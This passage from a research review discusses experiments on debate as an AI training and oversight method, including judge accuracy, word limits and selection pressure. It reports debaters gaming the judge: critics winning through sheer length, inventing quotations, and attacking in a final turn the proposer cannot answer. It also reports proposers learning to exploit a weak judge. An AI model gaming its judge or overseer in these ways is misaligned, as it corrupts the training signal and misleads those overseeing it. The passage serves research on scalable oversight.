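Training with debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Unlike the performance gap recovered on QuALITY, this percentage measures the trained model's own answers rather than the judge's. It is a rough estimate because there was only one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-alone peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

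The fact that accuracy did not decline under debate training matters more than the two-point difference. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they would probably keep training with the judge alone past that point.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. The proposer therefore had less chance to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. Training with the judge alone at this slower pace would show how much the slowdown mattered.

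The experiments also support the claim that the behaviour of prompted debaters does not reliably predict that of trained ones. The default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because the reward favoured attack. Training also overrode an instruction that told the proposer to give wrong answers. With that instruction, accuracy began much lower but reached a similar peak.

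### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues also disabled the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The judge's MCC held up best in ABA, less well in AB and worst in A, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and the rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge in AB. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had given no advantage.

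This result suggests that extra rounds, which had rarely helped at test time, can help once models have trained on them, at least when the judge has little ability. But the debaters didn't learn to argue well. The critic often invented quotations or accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer responded with capital letters and its own accusations. The judge still seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, which Kenton and colleagues consider only tentatively encouraging.

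### How the critic exploited the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. All the successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The researchers think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them somehow. However, a word limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

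Another experiment suggests that the judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions, and it learned to tell right ones from wrong ones. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

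They are less troubled by a dishonest critic, because after training the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. A 2026 experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, gives this view some support. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on easier maths problems with a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. In a version with more turns, it agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

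Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended between the accuracy from training with the judge alone and the accuracy from training with an answer key. The published curves cover a single random seed, so this ranking is uncertain, but they show that a judge can get worse while the model it trains improves.

This is possible because the proposer learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, not from the share of verdicts that are correct. In an invented example, 80% of solutions are right. A judge grading alone approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so 86% of its verdicts are correct. After debates, it approves 70% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, so 75.6% of its verdicts are correct. Debate lowers the judge's accuracy by about ten points but widens the gap between its approval rates for right and wrong solutions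 from 60 points to 68.

So a drop in the judge's accuracy doesn't by itself show that debate would be a bad training signal. The kind of error matters, which is why researchers need to report the approval rates for right and wrong solutions separately. But a critic that gets every solution rejected is too harsh to be useful, because right and wrong solutions then get the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

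### Why the baseline can move

Training also changes the solutions that the judge has to grade. The accuracy of a judge answering alone depends on those solutions, so its accuracy in a test-time comparison may not hold during training.

Suppose a judge approves every right solution and every persuasive wrong one, and rejects all other wrong ones. Before training, a model writes 60 right solutions, 10 persuasive wrong ones and 30 other wrong ones, so the judge is 90% accurate. After training against this judge, the model writes 70 right solutions, 25 persuasive wrong ones and 5 other wrong ones. The judge hasn't changed, but it is now 75% accurate. If the judge would be 85% accurate with debate in both cases, debate lowers accuracy by five points before training and raises it by ten afterwards.

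In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found signs of this without training a model. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question, and the researchers imitated training pressure by favouring those a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the share of solutions the judge approved but lowered the share that were correct. When the judge also saw a critique, selection no longer lowered accuracy. But on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so the baseline does not always get worse. The main results cover only 28 questions across three kinds of task.

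Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from also selecting the most damaging critiques, which suggests that an ordinary prompted critic might be enough. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than the judge alone. Selecting from 50 drafts can only find tricks that the model already uses on a given question, whereas training can develop a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic may never expose it. This difference could explain the conflicting results, but it needs a direct test.

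Gains at test time don't predict the results of training any more reliably than losses do. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique helped some judges, but a proposer trained against that critic could learn which errors the critic misses. The maths results also don't establish what would happen on tasks without definite answers, where Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.
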